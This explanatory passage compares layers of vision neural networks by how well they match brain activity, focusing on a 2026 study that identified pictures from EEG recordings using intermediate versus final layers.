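A layer that separates classes well can fail this kind of test too. If it gave all dog photographs the same vector, the regression would predict the same brain response to all of them. In a region where differences between classes make up only 40% of the variation in responses, the correlation could not exceed √0.4, or about 0.63. V1 responds to edges and their positions, which vary greatly among photographs of dogs, so the maximum correlation would probably be lower there than in a region that responds to objects.

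### Finding a picture from an EEG recording

Du, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, worked in the opposite direction and tried to identify the picture a person had seen from an EEG recording. They trained a small network to convert recordings into vectors that match a chosen layer's features for the same pictures. In the test, the network had to pick the right picture out of 200, each showing a kind of object absent from training. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. These are averages over ten people, with a separate EEG network for each:

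| Backbone | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy, best layer | Accuracy, final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on captions | 0.67 (stage 3) | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 0.45 | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.38 | 75.9% | 17.5% |
| InternViT (5.5 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 82.6% | 55.9% |

Du and colleagues tested eight backbones, and an intermediate layer was best in all of them. They chose the best layers using the test images, but the gaps of 23 to 58 points are too large to come from that choice alone.

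A bigger concern is that the transformers' final output was the CLS token, while their intermediate features were averages over patch tokens. Accuracy also declined across the later patch averages, so depth does matter, but the last column combines the effects of depth and token type. Du and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of fine detail in late layers. This explanation fits DINOv2-Giant poorly, because that model has the largest gap even though its late layers still group images by colour and texture in Mahaut and Baroni's comparison. The switch to the CLS token may explain much of its drop.

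Averaging over all patches also makes early layers look worse than they are. At one early layer of InternViT, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 78.1% when a small network learned which patches to emphasise in each picture. Averaging only the central patches also helped in early layers, but not in the deepest ones, where attention has already spread information about the object across the image.

Du and colleagues also measured what share of the top five pictures belonged to the same broad category as the correct one, such as animals or vehicles. For one participant, this share kept rising with depth in InternViT, while accuracy at finding the exact picture peaked in the middle. When the person had seen an ostrich, the intermediate layer ranked the ostrich first, followed by pictures that included a crib and a table, which also have thin legs. The final output returned mostly animals, including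 sheep, pigeons and dogs.

The task depends on details that distinguish one picture from 199 others, and the recordings came from electrodes over the visual areas at the back of the head. Both choices favour layers that keep shape and texture. With fMRI from the ventral visual cortex, the pathway for recognising objects, the best-matching layer can instead be at the end of the network. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) lists the last block of DINOv2-Base as that model's best match.

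A single layer is also a poor target for a signal that reflects several stages of vision. When Du and colleagues combined the predictions from layers 24 and 28 of InternViT, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 87.8%. Adding two more neighbouring layers raised it to 90.8%, but adding a fifth lowered it slightly, to 90.0%.
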